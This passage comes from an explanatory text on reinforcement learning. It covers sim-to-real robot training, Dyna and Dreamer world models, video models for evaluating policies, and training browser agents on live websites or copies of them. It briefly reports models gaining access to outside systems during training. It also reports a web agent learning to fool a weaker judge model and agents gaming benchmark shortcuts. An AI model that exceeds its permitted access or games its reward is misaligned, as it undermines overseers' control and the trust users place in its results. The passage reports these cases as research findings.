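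The simulated demonstrations came from a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular real scene. To make it, the researchers filmed the workspace with a phone and used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the camera images. Reconstruction took about ten minutes. The images show shape and appearance but do not directly measure mass or friction. The twin moves objects along specified paths and uses simplified shapes to check for collisions, so it can show where a block should go but reveals much less about how it might jam.

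After learning from the demonstrations, the policy practises in the twin, and the program stores these attempts for training on the real robot. The twin also tests the policy from many starting positions and picks out those where its success rate is low. Operators start real attempts from these positions, rather than random ones, and take control when the robot needs help.

The method reached nearly 100% success during training on four tasks: moving an object, inserting two kinds of block, and wiping a whiteboard. It needed about 20 minutes of real practice on average, at least 30% less than two methods that practised only on hardware. It averaged 95% success in a final series of tests.

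The 20 minutes are counted from the first reinforcement learning attempt on the real system, so they exclude the human demonstrations, building the twin and training inside it. Practice ends after ten successes in a row without help. A policy that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing that test, so the later tests are better evidence of reliability.

Simulated experience did not always speed up learning on the real system. For one insertion task, Xu and colleagues varied how many successful and failed attempts they transferred from the twin.

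| Successful twin attempts | Failed twin attempts | Real training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 20 | 0 | 3,500 | 100% |
| 30 | 0 | 4,000 | 90% |
| 20 | 20 | 4,500 | 90% |
| 20 | 40 | 7,000 | 70% |

With 40 failures in the store, the robot needed 40% more training steps than with no simulated attempts and ended with a lower success rate. The researchers had expected failures to help, as they do in RECAP, which learns from a robot's own failed attempts. They suggest that the twin's failures were mostly random and unlike the robot's. The twin's simplified contacts may have contributed. The small differences in the table are weak evidence, because 90% and 100% differ by only one failure in ten attempts.

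Real practice still made the policy robust in a way that the twin could not. After real practice, the policy lost little performance when the researchers added clutter or changed the lighting, while a policy trained only on demonstrations lost much more.

The robot also needs a reward it can measure. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a digital twin with a physics simulation to produce one for laboratory tasks. The simulator has exact positions, so it can score partial progress and check that the robot completes the steps in the right order. A network is trained to predict these scores from images and is then used on the real robot, together with a record of what the robot has already done. A person can still intervene during practice. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 98% of unaided attempts on average, after at most 25 minutes of real interaction per task.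 Learning was faster with these frequent rewards than with sparse ones, and starting from a policy trained in simulation made it faster still.

### When the simulated policy never succeeds

If a policy trained in simulation always fails on the robot in the same way, fine-tuning may have no success to reinforce. Wagenmaker and colleagues propose using the simulator to learn how to explore instead. Reaching a puck and moving it at all takes less precision than pushing it exactly to a goal, so exploratory behaviour may transfer to the robot even when a policy for the full task does not.

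The paper's theoretical example resembles the corridor of doors. Suppose a simulator copies the corridor correctly but leaves out a large reward in the last room. The best policy in the simulator turns away at the first door. If the real robot follows that policy and adds random actions, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of doors, as it did for the agent that chose at random. A policy that learned in simulation to reach every room can walk to the last one and find the reward.

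Wagenmaker and colleagues use a version of the simulation lemma in which the best policy in simulation falls short of the best real policy by at most 2H²ε on the real system. Here *H* is the number of steps in an attempt, rewards are between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest total variation distance between simulated and real transitions. In the worst case, adding random actions to the simulated policy cannot remove this loss without an exponential number of real attempts. With exploration policies, the number of real attempts grows only as a power of *H*, and the learner can come as close to the best policy as the designer wants, but only if the simulator is accurate enough and some policy can reach each relevant part of it.

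The constants in the theorem are too strict for practical use. In the corridor-like example with 30 steps, the condition requires ε to be at most about four in a million. By the formula above, direct transfer would then lose less than 0.01, which few owners would think worth recovering through real practice. The general bound on the number of real attempts also grows with the 16th power of *H*. The theorem proves that a simulator can help when its best policy does not transfer, but experiments would have to show whether this works on a robot.

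Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm that had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained to solve the task in simulation failed on the arm, even though training had randomized friction and added noise to observations. After fine-tuning, the policies still failed in all six runs.

For the alternative, the researchers trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million simulated steps. A separate network tried to identify from the state which of the 15 was acting. Policy *i* received the task reward plus a weighted bonus based on

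log q(i | s),

where q(i | s) is the probability that the network gave to policy *i* in state *s*. The logarithm is 0 when the network is certain and correct, and about −2.7 when it can only guess among the 15. Each policy therefore gained by behaving differently from the others, while the task reward kept it near useful behaviour. On the real arm, these policies pushed the puck often enough to give a learner good data, and all six runs solved the task.

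A result of six out of six against none is hard to explain by chance, but it comes from one task in which a failed push did no harm. If a simulator rated the ledge at the fork as too dangerous, exploration policies would send the robot across the real ledge to check. Some of those crossings would end in falls, so the robot would still need the protections used in any other risky trial.

### Whether simulation can be enough

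Some researchers argue that a large and varied simulation can replace real robot data, at least for some tasks. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, presents MolmoBot, a VLA trained only on simulated robot movements. The full dataset contains 1.7 million demonstrations, generated using more than 200,000 available indoor scenes. The developers varied the lighting, textures, friction and camera positions. Scripted planners produced the movements and the network learned to imitate them, so MolmoBot is evidence about simulated data and not about learning by trial and error.

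The developers tested MolmoBot on picking up and placing objects in four real settings at two institutions. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. A version of π0.5, a leading VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 39.2% of its 120 trials, despite training on more than 10,000 hours of real data. The 40-percentage-point difference is far too large to be chance, and it is strong evidence that useful robot policies don't always need real demonstrations.

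The paper attributes the gap to the training data, but the comparison does not fully isolate the data. The developers also trained MolmoBot-Pi0, which has the same design as the older model π0 but learned from the simulated demonstrations. It did much better than π0, which supports the paper's claim. But it led π0.5 by only seven points, at 46.5%, and 120 trials per model are too few to rule out chance. MolmoBot, which uses a different network, scored another 33 points higher. Both MolmoBot and MolmoBot-Pi0 also used networks already trained on ordinary images and text, so not all of their training data came from simulation.

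The results were weaker on doors. A specialist version opened 77.7% of the doors in a simulated test. In nine attempts on real doors, the robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, although hardware faults interfered. Greater variety in the simulator did not always improve real performance. Training on more demonstrations improved both simulated and real picking, but adding more kinds of object kept raising the simulated score after the real one had levelled off, so a team watching only the simulated score would have kept adding objects for little real benefit.

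Robots trained on hardware do some tasks that MolmoBot does not attempt. MolmoBot's simulator covers rigid objects and objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers. The robots in *π∗0.6* fold laundry, which depends on how cloth moves, and those in *RL Token* push plugs into sockets, which depends on tight contact. The MolmoBot test also compared two policies that had not practised in the test rooms, so it does not show that simulated demonstrations beat practice on the real task.

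A digital twin is a compromise in which the robot trains in a simulated copy of the place where it will work. Scanning that place takes minutes and no one has to invent thousands of rooms, but each new place needs another scan. If a company installs robots in 1,000 homes, and each home needs ten minutes of reconstruction and 20 minutes of supervised practice, the total is 500 hours, excluding travel, demonstrations and repairs. A laboratory with one robot and one bench would need only half an hour. It would have little reason to spend money training a policy for every possible room, though it could use one that somebody else had already trained.

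*MolmoB0T* acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation may still need data from the place where the robot works to be reliable, including records of the policy's own failures and of human interventions. It recommends focusing real data collection on tasks that are hard to simulate or that no scripted planner can demonstrate.

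## Learning the simulator from data

Nobody has good equations for a worn shirt or a tight plug, but a robot can record what happens when it handles them. A world model is a program trained on such records to predict the next observation from the current one and an action. ANYmal's motor network and the drone's residual model corrected simulators that engineers had written, while a world model can replace the whole simulator. An agent can also build a world model from its own trials while it is still learning its decision rule.

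### One real step, many imagined ones

Around 1990 Richard Sutton proposed a design of this kind called Dyna. In the version known as Dyna-Q, the agent keeps Q-learning's table of action values and a second table, the model, which records what each action led to. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent chooses an action, usually the one with the highest value, and observes the reward and the next state.
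2. It corrects the value of that action with the Q-learning formula.
3. It writes the reward and the next state into the model, under the state and action that produced them.
4. It picks at random a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, looks up the result in the model, and applies the Q-learning formula to this imagined step. It does this *n* times before acting again.

With *n* = 0, the method is ordinary Q-learning. Sutton notes that this kind of planning considers single actions rather than whole sequences, so it fits easily between real steps.

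In the three-step corridor, the model-free robot made four fruitless trips after the reward had disappeared before it switched to the detour. With Dyna, the robot records a reward of 0 in its model after the first fruitless trip. It then makes two imagined passes over the corridor, each working backward from the far end, which lower the value of starting down the corridor from 8.1 to 4.8. That is below the detour's value of 6, so the robot takes the detour on its next trip. If it picked the imagined steps at random, it would usually need more than six of them, but it would not need any extra real steps.

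A standard textbook experiment tests how much imagined steps reduce the real experience an agent needs, using a maze of 47 squares with a reward only at the goal. Every agent takes about 1,700 steps to reach the goal the first time. To learn a route close to the shortest, an agent needs about 25 episodes without imagined steps, about five with five imagined steps per real step, and about three with 50. Halfway through the second episode, the agent without imagined steps has learned only the last move before the goal, while the agent with 50 has learned moves for much of the maze.

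Early on, many of the imagined steps accomplish nothing, because they lead between states that both have a value of 0. A refinement called prioritized sweeping works backwards from states whose values have just changed, and often finds the best route through a maze five to ten times as fast.

### When the model is out of date

Two variations on the maze show what happens when the world changes after the agent has learned its model. In one, the experimenter blocks the short route after 1,000 steps and opens a longer one on the other side. The Dyna agent keeps trying the blocked route and receives no reward for a while. But each failed attempt corrects an entry in the model, and the agent eventually finds the new route.

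In the other maze, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps and the old route stays open. The Dyna agent never switches, because its model contains no shortcut and every simulated step strengthens its preference for the old route. A pessimistic error like this one keeps the agent away from the place where it would discover the error, whereas an optimistic error sends it there.

An extended version, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus of κ√τ to an action's simulated reward, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in the real maze and κ is a small constant. This agent does find the shortcut, but it uses extra real trials.

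Dyna-Q's table also stores only the latest result of each action, which is a serious flaw when results depend on chance. After two safe crossings and a fall, the robot's entry for the ledge was −8.29. The model now contains only the fall for the ledge, so 50 imagined crossings would all end in falls and lower the entry to −99.5, as if the one real fall had happened 51 times. A better model counts how often each result occurred and draws imagined results in the same proportions.

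### Practising in a compressed state

A robot's camera can produce too many different images to list in a table, so a neural world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of the best-known method of this kind. An encoder turns the sensor readings into a code. A recurrent network uses earlier codes and actions to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder learns to reconstruct the original readings from the code, which forces the code to keep their information.

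To practise, the program starts from a recorded moment and lets the policy act inside the model for 16 steps. It never has to draw the imagined images, so a single GPU can handle about 16,000 imagined states at a time. The policy is an actor-critic learner, and its critic estimates the value of whatever would follow the last imagined step. The program works out the return from the end of the rollout backwards:

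V(t) = r(t) + γ [ (1 − λ) v(t + 1) + λ V(t + 1) ]

Here r(t) is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 the return relies on the critic after one step, and with λ = 1 it uses all the predicted rewards before relying on the critic.

DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997. If the reward were the same at every step, the first 16 steps would contribute less than 5% of the return, and the rest would come from the critic's estimate. A short rollout reduces the errors that accumulate in the imagined states, but it makes the result depend heavily on the critic. DreamerV3 trains the critic on recorded rewards as well as imagined ones, which helps keep its estimates close to real returns.

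The world model must also learn separately from the policy. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), which tested an earlier version of Dreamer on robots, did not let actor and critic updates change the model, because such changes would have made its predictions too optimistic. Training could otherwise raise the predicted return by making the model predict better results for the same actions.

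### Short rollouts and second opinions

In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues built a method called MBPO to limit the errors that build up in a long rollout. It starts many short rollouts, some only one step long, from states recorded in real trials, so each begins without accumulated error. The policy can still learn about a long task because the starting states come from all parts of it.

The worst-case theory behind model-based policy optimization (MBPO) gave no reason to use data generated by the learned model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how fast a model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found that it grew slowly enough to justify short rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, which stood in for the real world, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as a strong model-free method did after three million.

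Another safeguard is to train several models on the same data from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the models tend to agree. Where data are scarce, nothing forces them to, and their disagreement is a warning. In 2020 several methods for learning from logs used such warnings. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends an imagined run with a large penalty if the models disagree by more than a set amount. A gentler approach replaces the predicted reward *r* with

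r − c u(s, a),

where *u* measures the model's uncertainty about an action, such as the spread of the predictions, and *c* sets how cautious the policy should be.

Suppose five models predict fall risks of 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 5% for a ledge that the robot has never crossed. The ledge's value averages 7.1 across the models, more than the detour's 6, but with a standard deviation of 1.8. With *c* = 1, the penalized value is 5.4 and the robot takes the detour. The penalty may make the robot miss a good route, since the ledge could be worth 8.9.

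Agreement among the models is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because they all learn from the same data. If the log covers only dry weather, all five can make the same wrong predictions about rain. When new trials are safe, designers can use disagreement the opposite way and give the agent a reward bonus for visiting places where the models disagree, because those trials will improve the models most.

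### The Dreamer series, from robots to Minecraft

Wu and colleagues trained four real robots without a hand-written simulator. A four-legged Unitree A1 started on its back. It learned to roll over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. It received 20 commands a second, or at most 72,000 in the hour. With the same amount of data, SAC, a popular model-free method, learned to roll over but not to stand. The researchers then pushed the walking robot with a pole, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

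A robot arm had to find three balls in one bin and move them to another. It earned a reward of 1 for grasping a ball, 10 for dropping it in the other bin, and −1 for dropping it back in the first bin. Within eight hours, it was moving 2.5 balls a minute. Two model-free methods learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back in the same bin.

These results showed that a robot could learn a useful world model and a policy together in a working day. But the walking result comes from one training run, and the tasks were simple. The arm handled the same three balls throughout, while Google's robots had to grasp unfamiliar objects. The walking robot also had help from a filter that removed fast motor commands that could have damaged it, and from people who moved it back when it reached the edge of its practice area.

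*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks in games and simulators with a single set of training settings. According to the earlier preprint, DreamerV3 had two hours of play to learn each of 26 Atari games. It beat the other methods in the comparison except EfficientZero, which searches ahead while it plays.

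The hardest test was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a video game that randomly generates a new world for each episode. The player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, including wood, tools and iron, and rewards are rare. Every DreamerV3 agent found a diamond within 100 million steps of play, or about 58 days of game time at 20 steps a second. The agents had no human demonstrations, although the researchers made blocks easier to break. None of the methods compared with DreamerV3 found a diamond. The world model made learning possible here, but 58 days of trial and error would be hard to repeat on a robot, which can break.

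Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without live practice. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and then practised only in its world model. The recordings contain nearly twice as much game time as DreamerV3's trials, but no untrained agent had to play the game to produce them.

The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from a large pretrained model and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. After practicing in the model, Dreamer 4 also outperformed its own imitation policy, especially at the harder stages. The diamond results show that a policy can learn a sequence of more than 20,000 actions without live practice,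 though not reliably. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

Two choices in the training guarded against optimism. A penalty kept the policy close to a frozen copy that imitated the human players. Half of the recordings used in the later stages of training came from successful attempts at particular tasks, but the world model learned to predict from only the other, unselected half, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict success too often.

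Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to play inside several learned models of Minecraft. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the next best. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player had never built. A policy trained there would learn that it can get a finished wall by placing only a few blocks, even though the result can look convincing in a video. Dreamer 4's model also has weaknesses. It keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in memory and sometimes changes the items in the player's inventory.

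### Video models for robots

Robots have no equivalent of thousands of hours of varied Minecraft play. Their recordings cover few places and mostly show competent demonstrations, so a model trained on them may learn little about the effects of clumsy movements. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a video model on 44,711 hours of human activity filmed from the person's point of view.

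These videos show what happened but not what commands would have caused it. A separate network therefore compresses the change between two successive frames into 32 numbers. A decoder has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and these numbers, so the numbers come to represent mainly the movement. The video model then learns to predict future frames from past frames and these "latent actions". To adapt the model to a robot, the researchers replace the layer that receives the latent actions with one for the robot's commands and train the whole model on a smaller set of robot recordings.

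A test on objects missing from the robot recordings compared ways of using one of the human video collections. The score measured, in decibels, how closely the predicted images matched the real ones. It was 19.95 without human video and 19.92 when the model learned to predict the videos without any actions. Latent actions raised it to 20.34, close to the 20.47 reached with measured hand positions. The gains are small, but they show that a model benefits much more from video when it can connect the changes to actions. In scenes unlike the robot recordings, human judges preferred the physics of the largest DreamDojo model to that of its starting model in 73.5% of comparisons.

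Gao and colleagues used the model to choose actions for a robot packing fruit. Five versions of a policy each proposed a movement, the model predicted the results, and another network picked the movement whose predicted result seemed closest to completing the task. In one group of policies, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single version. The test covered only ten scenes, and the policies were not trained in the model.

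Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, did train a policy in a video model. They started with a VLA and with recordings of demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and human corrections. The video model predicts what the cameras will see after a short sequence of actions. A second network scores how far each predicted image has progressed towards completing the task. The advantage of a sequence of *H* actions is

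A = (1/H) Σ V(predicted image k) − V(present image),

where V is the progress score and the sum covers the *H* predicted images. If the present score is 0.40 and the predicted scores average 0.46, the advantage is 0.06. As in RECAP, this number becomes a label on the actions that the policy learns from.

The progress score lets the program judge an action without predicting the whole task. The policy takes at most two sequences of actions before returning to a recorded scene, because Yang and colleagues expected errors in the video to build up. They tested the finished policies on a real two-armed robot. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

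| Training method | Sorting moving bricks | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Demonstrations and human corrections | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| PPO, a model-free policy gradient method | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| RECAP | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

The comparison with RECAP is the most informative because both methods used the same recordings and the same starting VLA. The figures are multiples of 5%, so each probably comes from 20 attempts. If so, RISE succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts and RECAP in 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. RECAP normally builds on a newer VLA that was not available to the researchers, so its scores here are weak evidence of how well it works in its original form.

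Further tests on the bricks suggest that imagined images are the main source of the gain. The policy scored 35% when trained without any imagined experience, 40% when it could propose new actions from recorded scenes, and 70% when it could also continue from the predicted scenes. The 70% is for the full method, which scored 85% in the main comparison, so differences of 10 or 15 points between single tests may be unreliable.

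The policy still needed a steady supply of real recordings while it practised. In another test, it completed 5% of attempts when recordings made up a tenth of the training data, 50% when they made up six-tenths, and 30% when they made up nine-tenths. The policy forgot what it had learned from the real robot when there were too few recordings, and it could not move far enough from the recorded behaviour to improve when there were too many.

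RISE replaces robot time with computing. Its video model took about seven days to train on 16 high-end GPUs. Each new task then took roughly three days on eight GPUs for the video model and another day for the progress score. That is about 770 GPU-hours per task before the policy starts to practise, compared with 20 minutes on one GPU to train a simulated ANYmal.

### Do good scores in a video model mean good robots?

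A robot team could save many hours of testing if it could use a video model to find out which policy works best. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), one of the systems built for this purpose, judges such a model by the correlation between policies' success rates in the model and on the robot. It also says the model should preserve the policies' ranking and the risks they pose, since a realistic-looking video may show the wrong result.

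Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model preserved the relative rankings of policies. It reproduced the movements of the robot's arm well but had difficulty with objects. Later systems report very close agreement:

- Gao and colleagues compared versions of a fruit-packing policy in 20 scenes and found a correlation of 0.995.
- *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six general-purpose policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions.
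- *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across three policies and four tasks.

Six policies are a small sample. If the correlation of 0.983 was calculated from their six success rates, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to nearly 1. That is still good agreement, and better than that of many hand-written simulators.

Video models also tend to overestimate success, which a correlation does not reveal. Gao and colleagues state that success rates in their model are often higher than real ones because it has trouble generating subtle failures. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it compared made tasks easier than they were on the robot, although it used only five real attempts per policy and task.

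*DreamTrue* (2026) shows where the excess comes from. It compared video predictions with results from a conventional simulator for four policies on three two-armed tasks. For the older video models, the best-fitting line was

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087.

A policy that succeeded 90% of the time would score about 91% in these models, but one that succeeded 10% of the time would score about 18%. The models showed robots completing tasks after failing to grasp the object. Extra training on the effects of different actions cut DreamTrue's average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and almost removed the overall bias. These figures measure agreement with another simulator, so the error against real robots could be larger. *ProWorld* addresses the same problem by adding simulated failures to its training data.

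The tests also differ in what the model has to do. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model receives the starting image and the sequence of actions the policy chose, and predicts the result. The policy never responds to the predicted images, so this test has the same weakness as replaying a recorded run. *ProWorld* runs the policy inside the model, which predicts joint positions as well as several camera views, so its lower correlation was measured on a harder test.

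### Where the data are thin

The close agreement in these tests applies to policies trained outside the model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. A policy trained inside the model is likely to do both.

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of steps in well-recorded situations and 20% in rare ones. If the original policy spends 2% of its steps in rare situations, the average error is about 1.4%, and the model would look accurate in a test. Training then leads the policy to a promising but rare way of doing the task, and it now spends 30% of its steps in rare situations. The average error rises to 6.7%, although the model has not changed. If the model's errors make this approach look better than it is, they may be the reason the policy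 adopted it.

A hand-written simulator can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations, but some of its rules, such as gravity, still apply there. A video model has to infer such rules from examples, and Gao and colleagues found that DreamDojo was still poor at simulating uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving. A learned model is therefore most useful for improving behaviour close to what the recordings show, and riskier for finding entirely new behaviour.

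The safeguards all limit how far the policy can depart from the recordings. Dreamer 4 keeps its policy close to human play, RISE returns to recorded scenes after two sequences of actions, and an uncertainty penalty discourages unfamiliar actions. These limits reduce improvement if the best behaviour lies outside the recordings. RISE also has no measure of when its predictions are less reliable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can produce physically impossible results in rare situations, and they leave imagination that accounts for uncertainty to future work.

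Dyna corrected its model by acting in the world, and the Unitree robot did the same throughout its hour of practice. Engineers can also do this in batches by running the latest policy on the robot, adding the results to the recordings and retraining the model. The new data cover situations that the policy now leads the robot into, including failures that careful demonstrators never produced. When the model is too optimistic, an agent in a maze wastes a few steps before it improves, but the robot on the ledge may have to fall to produce the data that correct the model.

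## Language-model agents: practising on live websites or on copies

Developers of language models that operate web browsers face the same choice between real trials and simulation as robot developers. Live websites respond just as they will when somebody uses the finished agent, but they can block the agent, change overnight or accept a real order. On a copy of a website, a mistaken order buys nothing, but the copy contains only what its builders put in. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gained access to outside systems during training and testing, and it moved the training of its most advanced models to a stored version of the web.

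### One training episode

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with about 4 billion weights, on live websites. Its task might be to find the cheapest waterproof jacket in size medium at a certain shop. The episode starts on the shop's home page. The model receives the instruction, a screenshot, the page's address and a list of open tabs. It writes some reasoning and then one or more tool calls, which are commands to the browser. Its 13 tools cover actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs.

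In one step, the model might click on the search box, type "waterproof jacket" and press Enter. The browser carries out these commands and returns a new screenshot and a short text describing what each command did, such as whether it opened a new page. The episode ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of steps, or when the browser fails.

A screenshot doesn't show what the agent has already tried, so by itself it doesn't have the Markov property. Yang and colleagues therefore give the model all of its earlier reasoning and the browser's text replies, but only the latest screenshot. A version trained without the earlier reasoning had success rates 9 to 24 percentage points lower on three tests. Including a second screenshot didn't consistently help, and it increased training from about 240 GPU-hours to 400.

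A shop's website does not report whether the agent found the right jacket, so a separate language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether the attempt succeeded, using the instruction, the answer, the recent screenshots and the command history. A success in the required format earns a positive reward, an attempt that ends because of repeated formatting errors earns a negative one, and anything else earns zero.

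The update is a policy gradient. The program makes several attempts at the same task and gives attempt *i*, with reward Rᵢ, the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

In the earlier example of two right answers in eight, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns the weights of 0.75 and −0.25 into advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. A single success in eight would get an advantage of 2.65, so rare successes count for more. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a sensible search at the start of a failed attempt also becomes less likely.

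The program discards a group if all its attempts get the same reward. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard for the current policy, and tasks where the website was down for every attempt.

### Practice on live websites

Before any practice, the model learned from 412 successful attempts across 70 websites by a much larger model with 235 billion weights. The researchers then selected about 2,200 practice tasks from a pool of 292,000, leaving out near-duplicates, tasks that overlapped with the tests, and tasks on obscure or unstable websites.

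The agent made about 54,000 live attempts, roughly 25 per task. It could take at most 15 steps per attempt at first and 30 later. The main training run took about 300 GPU-hours. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the model completed at each stage.

| Stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| After imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
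| After live practice | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |

All three tests use live websites. WebVoyager covers popular sites, Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on 136 sites, and DeepShop involves finding products that meet several conditions. On Online-Mind2Web, live practice added 20 percentage points, far too large a gain to be chance with 300 tasks. Averaged over the three tests, live practice accounted for more than half of the total gain, compared with less than a third for the robot that threaded shoelaces.

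The trained agent also beat the large model it had imitated, which averaged 62.3%. It scored close to some commercial agents from 2025, but that is a poor guide to how it would compare with those of late 2026.

Imitation mattered most for difficult tasks. On the hardest part of Online-Mind2Web, practice raised the success rate by 22.3 points after imitation and by only 2.3 points without it. As in the corridor of doors, an agent that almost never reaches the reward has little to learn from. But a model that started with 1,900 less strictly chosen demonstrations improved quickly at first and ended up worse than the one that started with 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavier imitation made the policy harder to change.

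With practice, the agent's average attempt on Online-Mind2Web fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9. The agent also more often tried to work out what was blocking its progress, doing so in 14.2% of steps before practice and 23.7% after 80 rounds of updates, based on a count of key phrases.

### What live websites cost

Live pages are slow to load. If an attempt takes ten steps on average and each step requires a five-second wait for a page, 54,000 attempts require 750 hours of waiting. Running a hundred browsers in parallel reduces this to 7.5 hours. Extra browsers are far cheaper than extra robots, so waiting is a smaller obstacle here than in robotics.

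The unreliability of live sites is harder to fix. The problems Yang and colleagues list include pop-ups, redirects, blocking, bot detection and network failures. Their software retries failed pages and records whether the website or the agent caused a failure. For the main results, they used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. They also give success rates that exclude blocked pages and lost connections, because the service makes the tests expensive to repeat.

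Websites also change between runs of the same test. A product may sell out, or a redesign may move the search box, so the same agent can get a different score a year later. Yang and colleagues warn that this affects comparisons on WebVoyager, the oldest of their three tests.

Actions that change a website's data cause other problems. Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, point out that an agent may make payments or otherwise alter a live site. Such changes also interfere with the update rule, which compares several attempts at the same task and assumes they all start from the same situation. If the task is to book the last room in a hotel, the first successful attempt makes the remaining ones impossible. Somebody would have to cancel the booking after every success, just as somebody has to crumple a shirt again after a robot folds it.

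Repeated attempts are also less useful when an action has consequences. Yang and colleagues report that the agent succeeded at least once in four tries on more than 90% of tasks. A user with a question about a product could run the agent four times and pick the best answer, but running it four times to buy a jacket might place four orders. That rate also shows that failures cluster on certain tasks, because if every attempt had an independent 68.4% chance of success, 99% of tasks would have at least one success in four.

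### The judge can be wrong

An agent that practises on real websites can still receive wrong rewards if a model judges its attempts. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with a smaller general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent earned higher rewards in training but completed far fewer test tasks. It had learned to produce attempts that the smaller model wrongly accepted. This is model exploitation, but the agent exploited a faulty judge rather than a faulty copy of a website.

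The researchers then trained a judge of the same size on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had already assessed. On 500 other attempts, the new judge agreed with GPT-4.1 in 89.8% of cases. An agent trained with the new judge averaged 68.3%, almost the same as with GPT-4.1. Using the new judge saved about $545 per training run, or 1.3 cents for each of some 43,000 judgments. Because it was trained to match GPT-4.1's assessments, it may share that model's mistakes, and neither judge has access to users' own views on whether they got what they wanted.

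### Rebuilt websites

REAL is a set of 11 websites that imitate well-known ones, including Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. It has 112 tasks. One is to book a stay in London for certain dates at a place the user has stayed before, and to send the landlord a message mentioning the earlier visit.

Garg and colleagues held constant everything in their website copies that could vary between attempts, such as prices, stock, messages and the date, so eight attempts at a booking can start from exactly the same situation. A developer can also set a copy to respond slowly or return an error, which nobody outside the company could do on the real site.

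A copy also makes many results easier to score. For a task that changes something, a program compares the website's stored data before and after the attempt and checks whether the differences match the expected changes. It can check that a booking has the right dates without relying on a screenshot. For a task that asks for information, a language model checks the answer against a list of requirements.

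When Garg and colleagues published REAL in April 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, completed 46 of the 112 tasks (41%), and GPT-4o completed 16. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these scores no longer show what agents can do. The paper tests existing models without training any, though it offers the websites and their scores for training.

The copies leave out some of the main difficulties of the live web, since users are already logged in and the sites have no CAPTCHAs or bot detection. An agent trained only on them would have little need to learn the reasoning about obstacles that became more common in OpenWebRL. Eleven sites are also a narrow sample, so an agent could learn their layouts instead of how to use websites in general. Garg and colleagues mention that agents could "game" WebArena, an earlier set of copies, through shortcuts that do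 not exist on real sites.

A copy can go wrong in the same way as the simulated ledge. Suppose one-click orders on the real site go to an old address often enough to make checking each order worth the extra time. If the builders of the copy gave each user only one address, one-click orders never go to the wrong one there, and the agent learns not to check. Adding an old address to some accounts would fix this, but the builders have to know about the problem.

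### A language model in place of the website

Rebuilding a website by hand takes work, so some researchers use a language model to simulate the environment. The model receives the history and the agent's latest action, then writes what the agent would see next. This is a world model that predicts text instead of camera images.

The Decoder's *LLMs could serve as world models for training AI agents, study finds* describes a test of this idea by researchers at the Southern University of Science and Technology, Microsoft Research, Princeton and other institutions. They used five text environments: household tasks, a science laboratory, puzzle stories, a shopping site and a collection of software tools.

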